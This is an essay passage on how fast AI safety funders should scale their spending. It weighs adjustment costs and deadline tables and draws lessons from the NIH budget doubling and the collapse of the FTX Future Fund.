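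This rule assumes the target stays where it is. If the target may soon fall back, the funder might have to pay F again to lower spending again, so it should wait for a larger gap than the rule implies.

### What a shorter deadline does

If AI is expected to arrive sooner (a shorter T), funders have less time to recover the cost of changing their spending. The best level of spending is also higher, so each year of delay does more harm.

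Both effects show up for a fund with $1 billion that earns 7% a year and knows when AI will arrive. The fund had planned to spend everything in ten equal yearly payments of $142 million, but then learns that AI is coming sooner. It can either keep paying $142 million a year until AI arrives or switch to larger equal payments that use up the money in time. The table compares the total gains from each option in years of work at the old budget, assuming that research grows with spending to the power of 0.3.

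| Years left | New yearly budget | Extra work per year | Total gain | Total gain if the extra money achieves nothing in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $167 million | 5% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | $244 million | 18% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | $381 million | 34% | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 2 | $553 million | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | $1,070 million | 83% | 0.83 | 0 |

Every year of delay hurts more as the deadline approaches, but the total gain from switching peaks at about three years and then falls. If new projects need a year to get going, the gain falls much faster. A change that costs half a year's work is then clearly worth making with three to five years left, breaks even with two and is a waste with one. (An uncertain date softens this, because the money may turn out to have longer than expected.)

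Squared costs also favour smaller steps near the end. With one year left, the funder in the first example should raise spending from $100 million to $200 million, rather than to $250 million. A jump to $400 million would cost 9 units, twice as much as staying at $100 million.

### What does it cost AI safety funders to grow?

AI safety funders face both kinds of cost. Redesigning how they approve grants is mostly a fixed cost, as was Open Philanthropy's re-ranking of its past grants after FTX collapsed. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving ran a project to speed up its grantmaking. It reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It can use the new process for every later grant without repeating the redesign.

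Faster approval also removes a check. It is too early to know whether the grants approved this way are as good as earlier ones.

Hiring is harder to do all at once. Coefficient Giving's staff expected in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, an extra $300 million a year would need three to ten new grantmakers, which is a lot for a field that probably has only 30 to 60. New staff also need managers, so hiring twice as many people in a year is likely to be more than twice as difficult. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, several funders worry about finding enough people to manage the money that is coming.

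This shortage may not have to slow spending so much. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled in a year and its grants grew about as fast, yet its staff thought a dollar did about as much good as before. They were judging their own grants, most of which had not yet produced results, but their view suggests the team had been short of people rather than good proposals.

Critics have also asked why well-known groups still need money if funders have so much of it. They point to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving's staff answer that some of these groups want other funders, that additional grants to them may not meet its standard, and that nobody has time to recheck every grantee's needs every few months. Coefficient Giving could reduce that work by letting trusted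 grantees expand without a full new investigation.

Staff time matters most for new organisations, because grantmakers may have to identify the need, find a founder and help plan the first year. Renewing a grant to a group that is doing well takes little work per dollar, so a funder can triple its renewals much more easily than its new projects.

Grantees' own limits vary in the same way. A research group can buy more computing power within weeks if sellers have it, but finding a good research manager takes much longer. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for more money for computing and for salaries high enough to compete for talent. Higher salaries can attract people from AI companies, but they can also leave funders paying more for the same researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen warn that if few extra scientists are available, a surge in funding mostly raises wages at first, and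 more people enter the field only later. If AI arrives soon, those people may enter too late to help.

Cutting funding can do more harm than the same increase did good, because people may have moved or left other jobs to do the work. Suppose spending an extra dollar now does 30 cents more good than saving it, but withdrawing that support next year does a dollar's worth of harm. The increase is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut is below 30%. A funder whose wealth is mostly in AI shares should take that chance seriously.

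### The doubling of the US health research budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US funder of basic biological research. In 1998, members of both parties in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The budget grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003, or 14% a year.

The budget then rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and did not grow in the next two years. By 2007, rising research costs had reduced what it could buy by about 11%.

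Freeman and Van Reenen found that researchers responded by applying more often, which made the competition worse:

| New grant proposals | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

In 2003, 51% of successful applicants won funding with the first version of their proposal. By 2007 only 28% did, and revising and resubmitting could delay a project by about a year. Researchers had less time for their own work and for reviewing other people's proposals. In the NIH's own laboratories, the number of lead researchers fell by 9%.

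Most of the harm came after the surge, and it didn't take a large cut to cause it. For example, a field with 1,000 researchers that loses 10% of them each year needs 100 recruits a year to stay the same size. Growing to 1,500 researchers in one year takes 600 recruits, but staying at that size takes only 150 a year, so recruitment falls by three-quarters even though the field doesn't shrink. If the field instead grows by 100 researchers a year for five years, recruitment peaks at 240 a year before falling to 150.

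Young researchers suffered most from this. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, researchers who have finished a PhD but don't yet have a permanent post. The number of lead researchers barely changed, so the postdocs later competed for few senior jobs.

The evidence that the surge wasted money is weaker. The number of US biomedical papers grew steadily instead of accelerating, and a study by Jacob and Lefgren, cited by Freeman and Van Reenen, found that winning an NIH grant had only a small effect on how much a scientist published. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. Freeman and Van Reenen also assume, without measuring it at the NIH, that adjustment costs rise more than proportionately with the size of the change in spending. The studies they cite find that changing research spending costs more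 than changing other investment.

The NIH also had no deadline. If medical research takes five years longer to grow, patients lose something, but the research is still useful when it comes. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter 2008 article by the same economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, acknowledges that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth.

A near deadline also weakens their recommendation to favour young researchers over equally good older ones. Young researchers have more years left to use what they learn, but that matters much less if transformative AI arrives in three years. AI safety funders can therefore learn more from the NIH about what happens to people when growth stops than about how fast to grow.

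### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried largely financed, launched in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). By the start of September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

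A new fund could move that quickly partly because it let other people choose grants. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets and usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. It also held an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks.

| How the fund found the grants | Number by June 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 | $73 million |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million |
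| Open call | 69 | $27 million |

More than half of the $132 million went to the 25 grants that staff chose themselves. So the fund reached its total mainly by making some very large grants, while the regrantors found many small ones. Only about $20 million went to AI.

FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's team, which included William MacAskill, resigned and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Reuters describes a student who had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, expecting a $158,000 grant that hadn't arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't find any, so he left the day after the deadline.

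Grantees who had already received money risked losing it, because US bankruptcy law allowed FTX's new managers to try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. Some tried to return their grants before anyone ordered them to. The forum post *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that the managers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, so it doesn't show what share of the Future Fund's grants was recovered. The deadline for new claims was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so some grantees waited two years to find out whether they could keep their money.

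The fund's collapse shows that a promise of several years' funding is only as reliable as the funder's own source of money. Fortune reports that Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried funder, put on hold payments that the news organisation ProPublica was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024. The collapse doesn't show that the fund grew too fast. If it had started with a tenth of the budget from the same source, it would still have collapsed, though fewer people would have depended on it.

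There is some evidence that sudden money also changed who applied. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a forum post from April 2022 about people who bragged that they could get a grant just by pretending to care about a cause. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how much money such people received. But if the share of insincere applicants grows with the budget, checking each application takes more work when grantmakers have the least time. One commenter suggested asking applicants to show something useful they have already done on the problem, which is easier to check than their motives.

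### Combining a jump with steady growth

A funder can raise its commitments in one step while raising its payments steadily. The funder with the $400 million target could immediately commit the first three years of the halving path, about $940 million. Knowing more money was coming, grantees could plan to hire in the second year, but nobody would have to spend $400 million in the first.

After the first year, though, the funder would still owe about $690 million. To be sure of paying that even if share prices halved, it would need either $690 million in safe assets or nearly $1.4 billion in shares. FTX's grantees would have been much safer if the money for their later years had already been in a separate account that FTX's creditors couldn't reach.

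Long commitments protect grantees, but they also make it harder for a funder to respond to new evidence. If a funder makes only three-year grants and a third of them end each year, it can't cut its total spending by more than a third in one year without breaking promises. Karnofsky, who expected to end more grants than usual in 2023, said Open Philanthropy tries to give organisations time to plan when it stops funding them. A guaranteed year of support after a decision not to renew would give grantees much the same protection as a three-year grant while tying up less money.

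Grantees can hold reserves too. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant for the university to save and use when funding levels off. If an AI safety funder gave $400 million a year for three years and grantees saved 10% of it, they would have $120 million. After a cut to $100 million a year, that would replace the lost money for about five months, long enough for many people to finish a project or find another job. Freeman and Van Reenen admit it is hard to tell how well such a fund would work.

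Funders can also agree on an expansion before they pay for it. When Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants, it sometimes rated the first million dollars of a grant well above the next million. A funder could divide future spending in the same way, by approving a research group's current budget and a larger one together and releasing the extra money when the group fills two senior posts or the funder's timeline shortens by an agreed amount. The group could prepare for the expansion in the meantime. With two years left, saving a year of preparation is worth half a year's work at the old budget, as the last two columns of the deadline table show. The extra planning would have to be very expensive to outweigh that gain.

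More frequent decisions also help. A group that needs money waits six months on average for the next deadline if a funder holds one grant round a year, but about six weeks if the funder holds four. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year and wants applications and evaluations to take less time, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

Another mixed approach is to expand proven grantees quickly while making small bets on new ones. Manifund gives its regrantors $50,000 to $400,000 each for early projects. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that larger funders backed only after Manifund's regrantors had. A bet this small costs little if it fails, and if it succeeds, a large funder has another grantee ready to grow. Coefficient Giving doesn't always start small. It bet $160 million on Resolution, a new organisation, from the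 outset. That saves years if the judgement is right, but it skips the earlier stage at which a funder could discover a mistake.

A slow funder also does less harm when there are other funders. Coefficient Giving, which was late to expand its technical safety grants, says it is glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already working in that area.

### When should a funder jump?

Funders don't have to raise all their spending at the same rate, because the costs of growth differ so much between kinds of spending.

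| Part of the increase | What makes it costly to change | Best way to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grants to proven groups with plans ready | Very little | Jump |
| Computing power for existing research | Very little, if sellers have it | Jump |
| A new approval process | A fixed cost | One thorough change |
| Grantmakers, new organisations and training | Costs that rise steeply with speed | Start early and grow steadily |
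| Permanent jobs paid for from risky assets | Harm from later cuts | Grow only as fast as reserves do |

Suppose existing groups are ready to use $120 million of the $300 million increase, and the other $180 million needs new staff and organisations. If the funder adds the $120 million at once and half of what remains of the $180 million each year, spending rises from $100 million to $310 million in the first year, $355 million in the second and $378 million in the third.

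The strongest reason to raise spending in one jump is that a funder far below its target loses a lot by waiting. Some opportunities also expire. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that training programmes can recruit talented young people who are choosing a career now. Those people may have gone elsewhere by the time a funder has a perfect hiring plan. Jumping makes most sense when the deadline is a few years away, grantees have plans ready and the money is secure.

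There is also a good case for steady growth, because the first part of an increase brings most of the benefit. On the x^0.3 curve, going from $100 million to $250 million provides 61% of the extra yearly research that going to $400 million would. Over three years, the halving path produces less research than an immediate jump, by only about 22% of one year's work at $400 million, and the funder spends $263 million less. So if rushing would waste even a modest part of the money, it is better to make a large first increase and smaller ones afterwards, especially when changes in the funder's wealth or timeline might soon reverse.

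This is still much faster than the NIH doubling. The halving path multiplies spending by 2.5 in its first year, about as fast as Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown since 2024. Coefficient Giving spent 2025 preparing for larger giving, with a nearly new leadership team and two new funds, so it had already done some of the work needed to grow before its largest increase. A funder that hasn't prepared should expect its first jump to cost more.

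A preference for steady growth doesn't justify growing very slowly, though. If the funder closes only 10% of the gap to its $400 million target each year, it will still be spending less than $200 million after three years. A funder that expects AI within five years can justify that pace only if growing is extremely costly or if it doubts that the target is right.
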